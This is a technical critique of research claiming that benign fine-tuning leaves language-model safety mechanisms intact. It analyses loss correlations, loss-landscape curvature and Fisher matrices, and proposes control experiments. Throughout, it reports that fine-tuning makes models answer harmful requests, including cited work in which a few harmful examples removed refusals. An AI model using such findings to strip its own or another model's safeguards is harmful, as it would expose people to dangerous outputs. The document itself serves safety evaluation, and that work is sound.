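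With mean harmful losses of 8.5 to 13.1, the losses on individual harmful texts could vary widely. Bach and colleagues' plot for Qwen has axes that extend to at least 20 on these texts. But the axes of the matching Dolly plot extend to 16, so the Dolly losses may not have been tightly clustered, unless a few outliers or a manual setting determined the range. Standard deviations would show how much the losses varied, but Bach and colleagues don't report them for the per-example losses.

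Spread is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the noise n would have to be about 18 times the spread s for the formula to give Llama-2's correlation of 0.056 on Dolly. More likely, training also shrank the differences in loss between texts. If the new loss is bL₀(x) + c + ε(x), the correlation becomes bs / √(b²s² + n²), which approaches zero as b does, however wide the original spread. The value of b would be small on Dolly because the model trained on such texts, but it could stay near 1 on harmful texts, which the model did not train on.

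So a wide spread of losses and little relevant training could together produce the whole contrast between harmful texts and Dolly, even without a safety mechanism.

A programming error that could inflate the harmful losses might also keep them in order. If the average wrongly included padding tokens, each loss would partly reflect the amount of padding, which depends mainly on the text's length, and fine-tuning does not change that length. Length would cause a similar problem if the correlations used total losses, because long texts have larger totals under any model. The paper's formula implies totals, but the low values on Dolly make it more likely that Bach and colleagues used averages.

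### How well unrelated models agree

A correlation of 0.99 seems less remarkable when compared with the agreement between models that share no weights. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained 18 small models on the same web text. Six were transformers, like Llama and Qwen, and the other twelve used the Mamba or RWKV architecture. They recorded the log-probability that each model assigned to about 78,000 words, each in its own sentence.

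From step 80 of training, the overall correlation between models was at least 0.93, even across architectures. None of the models had safety training, and the researchers had filtered out sentences that a classifier rated as likely to be toxic. Most of the agreement must come from the texts and the shared training data. After the earliest steps, three simple properties (how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how close its meaning is to the context) explained at least half of the variation in log-probability, and up to 98% in some cases.

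The comparison is imperfect because Michaelov and colleagues scored single words, while Bach and colleagues averaged over texts. Single words range from very predictable to very rare, so the spread of their losses was probably large. The result still shows that a stable order of losses need not come from a preserved mechanism, because these models had no common mechanism to preserve. A request for an obscure chemical procedure that is improbable under one model will probably be improbable under another.

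*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) subtracts this shared component by "double centering" the log-likelihoods of 1,018 models on 10,000 texts. A text's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities a model assigns to its tokens. The paper first subtracts each model's average over all texts, which removes differences in how good the models are overall. It then subtracts each text's average over all models, which removes differences in how hard the texts are. The remaining numbers show which texts are unusually easy or hard for a model compared with the other models.

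A researcher could apply the same procedure to the harmful texts by scoring them with a panel of base models, subtracting the panel's average for each text from the losses of the original and fine-tuned models, and correlating what is left. If r fell from 0.99 to, say, 0.3, most of the stability would have come from the texts. If it stayed near 0.99, the original model would have a distinctive pattern of losses that fine-tuning had preserved. That pattern might come from safety training, or equally from the chat format or the rest of the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

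*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* also uses the variance of the difference between two models' log-likelihoods to estimate how far apart the models are. This estimate assumes that both models predict the texts well, which is doubtful for texts with losses above 8. A simpler measure, the standard deviation of L₁(x) − L₀(x), would still help here because it shows how unevenly fine-tuning changed the losses, in the same units as the losses. In the example with spreads of 4 and 0.3, this standard deviation is 0.4 for both datasets.

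### Perfect correlation with a shared weight

Even if spread, text difficulty and programming errors were all irrelevant, a high correlation would not show that safety and ordinary tasks depend on different parts of the network. A model with a single weight, w, is a counterexample.

Suppose a model with parameter w has losses of 4 − 0.5w, 8 − 0.5w, 12 − 0.5w and 16 − 0.5w on four harmful texts. Its loss on the fine-tuning task is (w − 1)², and it refuses harmful requests as long as w is below 0.5. The original model has w = 0, so it refuses, and its task loss is 1. Fine-tuning moves w to 1, which reduces the task loss to zero and ends the refusals. The losses on the harmful texts are now 3.5, 7.5, 11.5 and 15.5. All four fell by the same amount, so r is exactly 1.

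In the toy model, safety and the task share the only weight, and fine-tuning switches off every refusal, yet the correlation is perfect. The model also reproduces the pattern in the mean losses. The harmful mean falls by 5%, from 10 to 9.5, while the task loss falls by much more, and the loss gap widens from 9 to 9.5.

Moving w back to 0.4 restores this model's refusals but raises its task loss from 0 to 0.36. A developer who took r = 1 as a sign of separate mechanisms would wrongly expect to restore refusals without losing any task performance.

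The example shows that the correlation would look the same if safety and tasks shared weights, but not that they do in real models, which have billions of weights.

### Comparing the correlation with refusals

In Bach and colleagues' experiments, the loss correlation hardly changes when refusals disappear or when they return. The three LoRA models kept correlations of 0.992 to 0.995 even though they had begun to answer between a fifth and a quarter of harmful requests unsafely. If the correlation reflected the state of the safety mechanism, one might expect it to change in both cases.

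The evidence that lower correlation goes with more harmful responses is slightly stronger for full fine-tuning, where Llama-2 had the lowest correlation and the highest harmful response rate. But Llama-3.1 after full fine-tuning had about twice the harmful response rate of Llama-2 after LoRA, even though their correlations were almost the same (0.990 and 0.992).

Bach and colleagues also tracked the correlations while they restored safety to Qwen. Each value below compares the model at that point with the original.

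| Point in the restoration | Harmful | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Start (fine-tuned model) | 0.9937 | 0.0142 |
| Intermediate | 0.9955 | 0.1454 |
| Third step | 0.9959 | 0.4596 |

The restoration reduced Qwen's harmful response rate from 24.7% to 1.5%, but the correlation for harmful texts rose by only 0.0022. Bach and colleagues describe this as the restored model realigning with the original "in harmful regions", but the change is too small to be strong evidence of that. If the plot used only the 50 harmful texts that guided the restoration, the 95% interval around the starting correlation would be about 0.989 to 0.996, which includes the final correlation.

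The Dolly correlation changed far more, and Bach and colleagues call its rise "functional recovery". By their own measure, though, performance on Dolly became slightly worse, with the mean loss rising from 1.2 to 1.4. The increase in r shows that the model's losses became more like the original model's, not that it did the task better. Part of the increase in r may follow directly from the method, because each restoration step shrinks the LoRA weights towards zero, and at zero the model is identical to the original.

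A low correlation is also weak evidence that a model has lost an ability. After LoRA, Llama-2's correlation on Alpaca was −0.055, but the model could still follow instructions. Its mean loss on Alpaca had fallen, and its score on the science test ARC-Challenge had risen from 43.3% to 44.4%.

Every correlation for harmful examples in the LoRA experiments therefore fits two explanations. The safety mechanism may be intact but suppressed, as Bach and colleagues believe, or the correlation may be insensitive to safety.

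The correlation may be insensitive to lost refusals, depending on which tokens Bach and colleagues scored. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, its harmful response rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and its predictions changed most over the first few tokens of the answer. Suppose that fine-tuning on Dolly has a similar effect on a random quarter of harmful requests, cutting the loss on each of the first five tokens of a harmful answer from 15 to 1 and changing nothing else. In a 300-token answer, this lowers the mean loss by 5 × 14 / 300, or 0.23. If the original mean losses have a standard deviation of 4, the correlation between losses before and after fine-tuning would be 0.9997, even though the model no longer refuses a quarter of the requests.

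With ten-token answers, the same change lowers the mean loss by 7 for the affected requests, and the correlation r falls to about 0.80. If the answers were that short, correlations of 0.99 would be evidence against a large, uneven change in how answers begin. If only the requests were scored, there is little reason to expect the correlation to depend on refusals.

A measurement can stay stable while a model's refusals change, as Cao and colleagues found with their classifiers. They defined "retention" as the distance between a classifier's scores for harmful and harmless requests in the fine-tuned model, divided by the same distance in the original model. At the last token of the request, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 and had almost no relation to the rise in harmful answers.

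The result was quite different a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template (the fixed text that marks the start of the model's turn). Median retention there was 0.87 in the models that kept their refusals and 0.38 in those whose refusals had weakened. Retention was lower in models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more (rank correlation −0.87).

These results favour the view that some information about harmfulness survives fine-tuning but affects the answer less, which is close to Bach and colleagues' interpretation. However, the evidence comes from activations rather than losses, and from a measurement that changed with refusals. The loss correlation has so far been nearly the same whether or not a model still refused, as was the result from the classifier at the end of the request.

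### Controls that would separate the two readings

The most useful control would be a model that never had safety training, such as the base version of Llama-2 7B. One could fine-tune it on Dolly with the same settings and compute the correlation between its losses on HEx-PHI before and after. A value near 0.99 would show that the correlation can be this high without a trained refusal mechanism. A much lower value, perhaps 0.6, would suggest that safety training gives harmful texts a pattern of losses that is unusually resistant to fine-tuning. The base model would need the same chat template as the chat model, since an unfamiliar format could change the losses by itself.

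A second comparison would use fine-tuned chat models that stayed safe, such as most of those that Cao and colleagues trained on school arithmetic. If the harmful correlation were 0.99 in both the safe and the unsafe models, it would not distinguish them. The comparison would need several seeds, because Cao and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same model and dataset differed in harmful compliance by a median of five percentage points and by up to 26.

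The benign controls should resemble the harmful set in form. For each HEx-PHI instruction, a researcher could write a harmless one of similar length and wording, such as a request for how to paint a house in place of one for how to break into it. Both sets should go through the same program, with the same template and treatment of missing answers. They should also have a similar mean and spread of losses before fine-tuning, which might require rare or technical subjects for the harmless requests. As a similar precaution, Cao and colleagues repeated their test on harmful and harmless requests of matched length, and their result held.

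Harmful requests paired with refusals would test the mechanism more directly, since the loss on "I cannot help with that" depends on the model's tendency to refuse. This kind of measure is likely to react to a loss of safety. Hu and colleagues tracked their margin between "I" and "Sure" as they fine-tuned several models. For Llama-3.1 8B, it fell sharply after training on a single harmful example and stayed fairly stable after a single benign one. A test on Bach and colleagues' models should report the mean refusal loss as well as the correlation r, because r would not reflect a uniform fall in the probability of refusing.

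A rank correlation should also accompany the Pearson value. Bach and colleagues describe their result as preservation of the "loss ranking", but Pearson's r can be high when the ranking is mostly random. Suppose 49 texts have unrelated losses before and after fine-tuning, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in each case, and one more text has a loss of 30 both times. Pearson's r is then about 0.89, while Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the losses, is about 0.06. The overall r could also be high if some of HEx-PHI's harm categories have much higher losses than others, even if the order within each category had changed, so it would be worth computing the correlation within categories too.

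Confidence intervals for these values should come from resampling the texts, because the standard formula assumes roughly normal losses and is unreliable with outliers. Except for the additional training runs, these checks need only the existing models and a few thousand short texts. Nobody seems to have published these checks or an independent replication of the original correlations.

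## Comparing curvature on a two-dimensional slice

The third premise of the hypothesis concerns the curvature of the loss surface, which cannot be determined from the mean losses and loss correlations. To study it, Bach and colleagues moved each model's weights in small steps along two directions, recorded the loss at every step, and compared the curvature of the resulting surfaces. They call the result "direct confirmation" that fine-tuning leaves safety-relevant regions structurally intact.

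A slice is a cross-section containing every setting of the weights that one can reach by adding multiples of two fixed directions. In a model with eight billion weights, it leaves out all movement at right angles to those directions.

### How the comparison works

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run a fixed set of validation texts through the model and add up the gradients of the loss. Keep the entries for the attention layers and for the MLP layers, which process each token separately.
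2. Multiply the entries of this gradient, g, by random factors. One random seed gives the direction d₁ and another gives d₂.
3. Add λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ to the weights, where each coefficient takes 20 values between −0.01 and 0.01. This produces 400 settings of the weights.
4. Compute the loss on the same 32 texts at each setting, which gives a 20 by 20 map.
5. Turn the loss map into a curvature map by estimating the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives along the two axes. The standard estimate adds the losses at a point's four neighbours, subtracts four times the loss at the point itself, and divides by the squared grid spacing.
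6. Correlate the curvature map of the original model with that of the fine-tuned model.

The structural difference is then

structural difference = (1 − |corr(∇²L₀, ∇²L₁)|) × 100%

Here ∇²L₀ and ∇²L₁ are the curvature maps before and after fine-tuning, and corr is the Pearson correlation across grid points. A score of 0% means one map is an exact linear function of the other, and a score of 100% means they have no linear relationship.

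### The reported scores

Bach and colleagues give scores for one model, Llama-3 8B. The loss differences in the last two rows are the fine-tuned model's loss minus the original model's loss at the same grid point.

| Measurement | Harmful texts (HEx-PHI) | General texts (Alpaca) |
|---|---|---|
| Structural difference, main figure | 1.46% | 20.37% |
| Structural difference, LoRA figure | 12.79% | 71.98% |
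| Mean loss difference, main figure | −0.346 | −0.257 |
| Standard deviation of loss differences, main figure | 0.387 | 0.810 |

The structural differences correspond to correlations of 0.985 for harmful texts and 0.796 for general texts in the main figure, and 0.872 and 0.280 in the LoRA figure. The maps for harmful texts therefore match better in both figures.

It is unclear which fine-tuning method the main figure shows, because the caption does not name one. The text refers readers to the appendix for LoRA results, which suggests the main figure shows full fine-tuning. But the experiment description specifies LoRA throughout, and Bach and colleagues had already published the same figure in the preprint, which contains no other full fine-tuning results.

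Both possibilities are a problem for the hypothesis. If the main figure shows full fine-tuning, then LoRA disturbed the curvature pattern for harmful texts much more than full fine-tuning did, although the loss correlations for Llama-3.1 differ slightly in the opposite direction. If the main figure shows LoRA, then what looks like the same measurement gave 1.46% once and 12.79% another time. With that much variation between runs, the gap between 1.46% and 20.37% would be much weaker evidence.

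The standard deviations show that fine-tuning changed the loss less evenly across the grid for general texts than for harmful ones. Bach and colleagues write that the absolute differences are smaller for harmful texts "across all percentiles", but at the 60th percentile the difference is slightly larger for harmful texts (0.388 against 0.380). The average shift is also larger for harmful texts.

The larger spread on general texts comes from a minority of grid points. Over much of the grid, fine-tuning shifted the general surface more evenly than the harmful one. Between the 10th and 60th percentiles, the differences range from −0.445 to −0.283 for general texts and from −0.603 to −0.242 for harmful texts. At the 90th percentile, the difference is 0.672 for general texts and 0.099 for harmful texts.

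Alpaca resembles the training data, so it is as weak a control here as it was in the loss correlations. Bach and colleagues report no curvature scores for the less similar datasets they added to the loss correlations.

### What the Laplacian measures

Let F(λ₁, λ₂) be the loss at θ + λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂. Differentiating twice along each axis and adding the results gives

∇²F = d₁ᵀHd₁ + d₂ᵀHd₂

where H is the Hessian at the shifted weights. Each term is the curvature in one direction multiplied by the squared length of that direction. Every number in the map is therefore a weighted sum of two curvatures, out of billions. In machine learning, most of the Hessian's eigenvalues (the curvatures along its own natural axes) are close to zero and a few are large, as *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) notes, so the choice of directions matters a great deal.

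A handful of random slices can give a rough estimate of the sum of all the curvatures in the full space. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) show in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* that the average of dᵀHd over many draws of d equals this sum if the entries of d are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

This result does not hold for scaled gradients. If the random factors are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of one, the average of dᵀHd is Σ gᵢ²Hᵢᵢ. Weights with large gradients dominate this sum, which omits the Hessian's off-diagonal entries, the ones that describe how weights interact.

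Adding the two curvatures also hides changes that cancel. If fine-tuning raised d₁ᵀHd₁ by 50 and lowered d₂ᵀHd₂ by 50 at every point, the map would not change.

### Why the score depends on cliffs

On an exactly quadratic surface, the Hessian is the same everywhere, so every entry in the curvature map is the same number. For example, the toy loss 2 + 50a² + 0.5b² has a Laplacian of 101 at every point. The map's standard deviation is then zero, and the correlation formula divides zero by zero, so the structural difference between two models on this surface would be undefined even though their curvature is identical. In practice, rounding errors would make the entries vary a little, and if those errors were unrelated between the two models, the structural difference would be close to 100%.

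Bach and colleagues ran all computations in bfloat16, a number format in which values between 8 and 16 come in steps of 0.0625. Unless their program stored the losses more precisely, the Laplacian would combine five coarsely rounded numbers, and the rounding error could exceed the slight curvature near the middle of the grid.

The score therefore measures how curvature varies across the grid, which depends on how far the surface departs from a quadratic. This variation differs from the curvature at the model's own weights, which determines the effect of a small displacement in the Taylor expansion.

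The largest departures are probably steep rises away from the centre. In cross-sections for Qwen 2.5 7B, Bach and colleagues found that the loss on harmful texts rises sharply at similar positions in both models, a pattern they call a "cliff". A few such points can largely determine the score. Suppose that 324 grid points have four neighbours each, and that 20 of them lie on a cliff where the Laplacian is 100 in both models. Suppose also that the two models' values at the other 304 points are unrelated, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. The correlation is then about 0.986 and the structural difference is 1.4%, almost the same as the published figure for harmful texts.

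A shared cliff may have nothing to do with safety. The loss axes in the main figure extend to 20, whereas a model that guessed uniformly among Llama-3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.8. A model with a loss near 20 barely works as a language model. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) describes a "value explosion" in plots of some networks, where shifting the weights makes the layers' outputs change uncontrollably. If the cliffs have a similar cause, they mark where these outputs become unstable, and this might well happen at similar distances in the original and fine-tuned models because their weights are similar.

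The plots for general texts are also puzzling because their loss axes start at about 6, although the model's mean loss on Alpaca was below 2 both before and after fine-tuning. The grid does not include the unshifted model, because twenty evenly spaced values from −0.01 to 0.01 skip zero. The axis limits may cut off the bottom of the surface. If they don't, either even the smallest steps on the grid damage the model badly, or Bach and colleagues scored these 32 texts differently.

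### Large changes with a score of zero

Even without cliffs or rounding errors, the score can miss large changes in curvature. The examples below use maps with only four points.

| Change after fine-tuning | Original map | Fine-tuned map | Correlation | Structural difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature grows tenfold | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1 | 0% |
| Every valley becomes a ridge | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1, −2, −3, −4 | −1 | 0% |
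| Curvature rises by 100 everywhere | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 101, 102, 103, 104 | 1 | 0% |

If curvature increased tenfold, a model would be far more sensitive to further training, because the curvature term would change the loss ten times as much for the same small step. The score would stay the same, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The score also uses the correlation's absolute value, so the correlation of −1 in the ridge example counts as perfect preservation. Nothing suggests that such a reversal happened in Llama-3, but publishing the signed correlation would rule it out.

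Changes in curvature outside the slice don't affect the score either, and the slice leaves out billions of directions. Suppose a model has three weights and a loss of a⁴ + b⁴ + kc², and the slice moves only a and b. The Laplacian on the slice is 12a² + 12b², whatever the value of k. If k is 1 at the original model's position and 1,000 at the fine-tuned model's, the curvature along c rises from 2 to 2,000, but the structural difference is zero.

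The score also leaves out slopes, which can change without affecting any second derivative. This omission could be serious for harmful texts, where the slope term may well be large.

### Whether the two directions are nearly orthogonal

Because d₁ and d₂ are two random scalings of the same gradient, they point partly the same way unless the random factors average out to zero. Bach and colleagues write that they are approximately orthogonal "due to the high dimensionality of the parameter space", which would be correct for two independent random vectors. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) gives the expected cosine between such vectors as roughly √(2/(πn)) in n dimensions, or about 0.00001 for eight billion weights.

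Let sᵢ and tᵢ be the factors for weight i in the two directions, all drawn independently from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If no small group of weights dominates the gradient, then

cos(d₁, d₂) = Σ sᵢtᵢgᵢ² / √(Σ sᵢ²gᵢ² × Σ tᵢ²gᵢ²) ≈ μ² / (μ² + σ²)

The products sᵢtᵢ average to μ², and the squares to μ² + σ². If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ is 1/2 and σ² is 1/12, so the cosine is 0.75 and the angle between the directions is about 41 degrees. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1 instead, the cosine is close to zero. Bach and colleagues do not specify the distribution, so we can't tell which case applies.

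The number of factors also matters. Bach and colleagues apply them to "different parameters", and in PyTorch, a widely used software library, a "parameter" is a whole weight matrix. If they mean the word in that sense, there would be only 224 factors per direction, because Llama-3 8B has 32 layers with seven attention and MLP matrices in each. Even if the factors had a mean of zero, the cosine would then typically be around 0.05 in size, or more if a few matrices dominated the gradient. The directions would still be nearly orthogonal, but 224 factors are a much weaker reason to expect this than eight billion dimensions.

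With factors between 0 and 1, each direction would lie about 30 degrees from the gradient, and the Laplacian would include much of the same curvature twice. If the factors averaged zero instead, both directions would be nearly orthogonal to the gradient and to each other, though still "gradient-informed" in the sense that they would move the weights with large gradients the most.

A bigger problem would arise if the two models were plotted along different directions. Bach and colleagues generate the vectors "for each model", which could mean that they recomputed the gradient after fine-tuning. The maps would then show different planes, and corresponding grid points would not represent the same change in weights. If the new gradient were also half as long and nobody corrected for its length, the same coefficients would cover half the distance, and a cliff near the edge of the original map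 would be off the grid in the new one. Using the original model's directions for both maps would avoid these problems.

### Curvature depends on the scale of the weights

Two sets of weights can produce the same outputs but have very different curvature. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its loss is (ab − 1)². At a = b = 1, the second derivatives along a and b are both 2, so the Laplacian is 4. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, ab is still 1, but the second derivatives are 0.02 and 200, and the Laplacian is about 200.

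*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this for networks that use rectifiers, units that replace negative values with zero. Multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing the next layer by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the gradient and the Hessian. The right choice of number can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large, provided the Hessian there is not zero.

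Li and colleagues showed that plots of the loss can easily mislead when solutions differ in the size of their weights. They trained an image classifier with batches of 128 and 8,192 examples and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked flatter without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, and sharper with it. Small batches gave better results on new images in both cases, so the plots mostly showed differences in the size of the weights.

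Their remedy, filter normalisation, takes a random direction and rescales each neuron's part of it (or each filter's, in an image network) to the length of the corresponding weights in the model. A coefficient of 0.01 then changes every neuron's weights by 1%. With this correction, sharper-looking solutions did have higher test error. Bach and colleagues describe no such normalisation, so the relative change in the weights produced by their coefficients of up to 0.01 is unknown.

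The same ambiguity affects language models. An attention layer compares tokens using a query matrix and a key matrix. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that one can transform the query matrix and make a compensating change to the key matrix without altering the output. For example, one can multiply the query matrix by 10 and divide the key matrix by 10. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue in *Hide & Seek* that existing measures of sharpness fail for transformers because of these symmetries, and propose measuring sharpness in a space where all equivalent weight settings count as a single point. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) applies the same idea to slices to remove the redundant scale directions.

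This objection is weaker against Bach and colleagues than against comparisons of separately trained networks. Their fine-tuned model started from the original model's weights, and fine-tuning is unlikely to have rescaled any layer by a large factor. The two models' curvatures are therefore on roughly the same scale, and a common factor would not change the correlation anyway.

Even so, the choice of slice depends on those units, because the gradient does. Suppose we multiplied the query matrices by 10 and divided the key matrices by 10 in both models. The models would behave exactly as before, but a step along the new gradient, measured in the original units, would move the keys 10,000 times as far relative to the queries. The slice would therefore be almost entirely different. Repeating the measurement after such a rescaling would be an easy way to check how much the structural difference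 depends on the arbitrary choice of units.

### How far one slice can represent the rest

Li and colleagues warn that a surface that looks like a bowl in a random low-dimensional slice may still curve downwards in many other directions. Böttcher and Wheeler illustrate this with a function that curves upwards in 1,000 directions and downwards in 900. Random slices through its saddle point often look like a minimum. Böttcher and Wheeler recommend using the directions in which the surface curves most strongly upwards and downwards. Finding these directions doesn't require computing the full Hessian, and they demonstrate the method on image classifiers with up to seven million weights.

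A large language model can also look robust or fragile depending on the direction in which its parameters are changed. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, plotted the performance of Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and other models along different lines through parameter space. Performance stayed nearly constant for some distance along random directions but collapsed almost immediately along the most damaging direction they could find. For Qwen, the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca was more damaging than random directions but less damaging than the worst one.

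These plots track the share of generated answers that are correct or safe. When Chen and colleagues used likelihood-based benchmarks instead, the surface was smooth, with no sharp-edged basins. A plot of loss may therefore show no abrupt change at the point where a model stops refusing.

Chen and colleagues also calculate how much can be inferred from a sample of random directions. In one test of safety on Qwen, they conclude with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the score intact at a given distance. The calculation is the same as for repeated coin tosses, and it requires at least 44 random directions without a failure. With the same confidence, a single successful direction would show only that at least 1% of directions are like it. Bach and colleagues report one pair of seeds, so they cannot tell how typical their slice is, even among slices made the same way.

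### What similar curvature maps can support

For each set of texts, the two maps show one surface around two nearby points. If the directions were the same for both models, similar maps mean that the curvature pattern changes little between those points. The scores then support the fairly narrow conclusion that, in this slice, fine-tuning Llama-3 changed the curvature pattern less for 32 harmful texts than for 32 Alpaca texts. Alpaca's similarity to the training data could explain this difference without a separate safety mechanism.

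The LoRA figure is more informative about safety because it uses the same training settings as the main experiments, which sharply raised Llama-3.1's harmful response rate. The curvature maps can therefore have a correlation of 0.872 even when the model has lost many of its refusals. Interpreting that value would also require the correlation for a fine-tuned model that kept its refusals, and the correlation for a single model on two different sets of 32 harmful texts.

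A more direct experiment would use the displacement Δ between the two models as one axis. The slice would contain both models, with the original at a coefficient of 0 and the fine-tuned model at 1. At each point, one could record the loss, the log-odds of refusal on harmful requests, and the judged answers. If the model stopped refusing somewhere between 0 and 1 while the curvature of the harmful loss stayed almost constant, that curvature would be a poor indicator of whether the safety mechanism still worked.

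## Curvature measured across the network's layers

Bach and colleagues' slice moves weights in many layers at once, so it cannot show where in the network the curvature changed. Two other groups, Guo and colleagues and Springer and colleagues, estimated how sensitive refusals are to each weight matrix separately. Both groups' conclusions seem to contradict the idea that fine-tuning leaves a safety region undisturbed. Guo and colleagues found that a little benign fine-tuning made refusals much more sensitive to weights in the last layer. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can come to move weights along the directions that safety depends on, even if it starts at right angles to them.

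### The Fisher matrix and its empirical version

Both groups replace the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, which needs only first derivatives. Let g(x, y) be the gradient of log p(y | x; θ), the log-probability of answer y to prompt x. The Fisher matrix is

F = average of g(x, y) g(x, y)ᵀ

where the average runs over prompts and over answers that the model itself generates. For a direction v of length one, vᵀFv is the average squared slope of the log-probability along v.

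The Fisher matrix F is also a kind of curvature. If the weights move by a small Δ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new distributions of answers, which is zero when the two are identical, is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that F is the Hessian of this divergence.

The Hessian of the loss on a particular text differs from the Fisher matrix. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) splits that Hessian into two parts. One part equals the Fisher matrix for losses such as cross-entropy, and the other shrinks towards zero as the model predicts the text better. The Fisher matrix should therefore approximate the Hessian well for refusals that a safe model predicts confidently. It could approximate the Hessian poorly for Bach and colleagues'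 harmful texts, whose mean losses were above 8.

Researchers often use the "empirical" Fisher matrix, which replaces the model's own answers with fixed answers from a dataset. Kunstner and colleagues point out that, despite its name, this is not an estimate of the Fisher matrix. If a model fits every answer almost perfectly, all the gradients are close to zero and so is the empirical Fisher matrix, while the Hessian generally is not. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) calls the empirical version "considerably less useful" as a measure of curvature.

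The way Fisher values are calculated can affect results. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared five ways of calculating them for a method that protects important weights while an image classifier learns new tasks. On the harder of two benchmarks, final accuracy was 84.9% with the exact calculation and 83.3% with the empirical one. On the easier benchmark, the accuracies were almost equal, but one common shortcut needed a protection setting orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation did. The absolute size of a Fisher value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

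A full Fisher matrix for eight billion weights would be as unmanageable as the Hessian, so researchers compute a separate one for each weight matrix, or block. They often report only the top eigenvalue of each Fisher matrix, which is the largest value of vᵀFv over all unit vectors v. Guo and colleagues call this value "sharpness".

Measuring curvature block by block leaves out interactions between layers. Suppose a model has one weight in each of two layers, and all four entries of its Fisher matrix are 1. Raising both weights by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.02, whereas raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives zero. Calculating from the separate blocks gives 0.01 in both cases.

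### Guo and colleagues' measurements

Guo and colleagues started from the chat versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which already refuse most harmful requests. They trained each model further on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. This lowered the harmful response rate on HEx-PHI to zero, from 6.2% for Llama and 7.3% for Qwen. They call the resulting models Align-10k.

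They then applied full fine-tuning with 100 Alpaca examples, making five passes in batches of 20, for 25 updates in total. The harmful response rate rose to 59.6% for Llama and 67.5% for Qwen. The training also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, from 63.1% to 47.2%.

For comparison, they trained the original chat models on SciQ, a set of science questions, and then also fine-tuned the resulting models on 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's SciQ accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%.

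The curvature measurements use empirical Fisher matrices computed on 100 harmful requests, with refusals as the target answers, and on 100 SciQ questions, with the correct answers as targets. The layer numbers in the results match Llama, which has 32 layers, and not Qwen, which has 28.

| Measurement | Refusals | SciQ answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the strongest direction, original chat model | 0.491 | 0.271 |
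| Share of the five strongest directions, original chat model | 0.657 | 0.516 |
| Estimated number of important directions | 8 | 11 |
| Change in the last layer's top eigenvalue after 100 Alpaca examples | × 11.2 | × 1.2 |

The shares are fractions of the sum of the 64 largest eigenvalues. The last row is for the down-projection, the matrix that carries an MLP layer's output back into the network's main stream of activations.

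The extra safety training lowered the top eigenvalues for refusals about a hundredfold across most of the network. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, they fell further in the middle layers but rose in the final ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on a narrow "routing" pathway near the output, and that benign fine-tuning disrupts it but leaves most of the model's internal knowledge of harmfulness intact.

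The concentration of curvature in a few directions is weaker evidence for such a pathway than it seems. A Fisher matrix built from 100 examples has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, even when the weight matrix has tens of millions of entries. This limit applies to both datasets, so it can't explain the difference between them. The wording of the answers might explain it, because refusals resemble one another much more than answers to science questions do, and similar answers tend to produce similar gradients.

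A small similarity would be enough. Suppose all 100 gradients in a block have the same length and every pair has the same cosine, c. The strongest direction's share of the top 64 eigenvalues is then

(1 + 99c) / (64 + 36c)

A cosine of 0.37 gives a share of 0.49, and a cosine of 0.18 gives 0.27, close to the published averages for refusals and SciQ, respectively. These assumptions are too simple to reproduce the shares of the top five directions. Still, a fairer comparison would use harmless answers as repetitive as refusals, such as "I'd be happy to help with that".

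### Can curvature be both preserved and eleven times higher?

Guo and colleagues found the elevenfold rise for refusals, while Bach and colleagues found that curvature barely changed for harmful texts. The two results may be compatible, because fine-tuning could make refusals much less certain without changing how the loss on a fixed harmful text curves.

The statistics also differ, since the top eigenvalue measures the size of the curvature and Bach and colleagues' slice score does not. The models and training methods differed too, so both results could be correct.

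### A test with two possible answers

Part of the change in the empirical Fisher matrix arises because the model refuses less often. Suppose a model can only refuse, with probability p, or comply, with probability 1 − p, and its single weight, z, is the log-odds of refusal, ln(p / (1 − p)). The slope of ln p with respect to z is 1 − p, so the empirical Fisher value for a refusal target is (1 − p)², which increases as p falls.

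The true Fisher value is the average squared slope over both answers, weighted by the model's probability of each. The squared slope is (1 − p)² for refusal and p² for compliance, so the average is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). In this example, the second derivative of the refusal loss is also p(1 − p).

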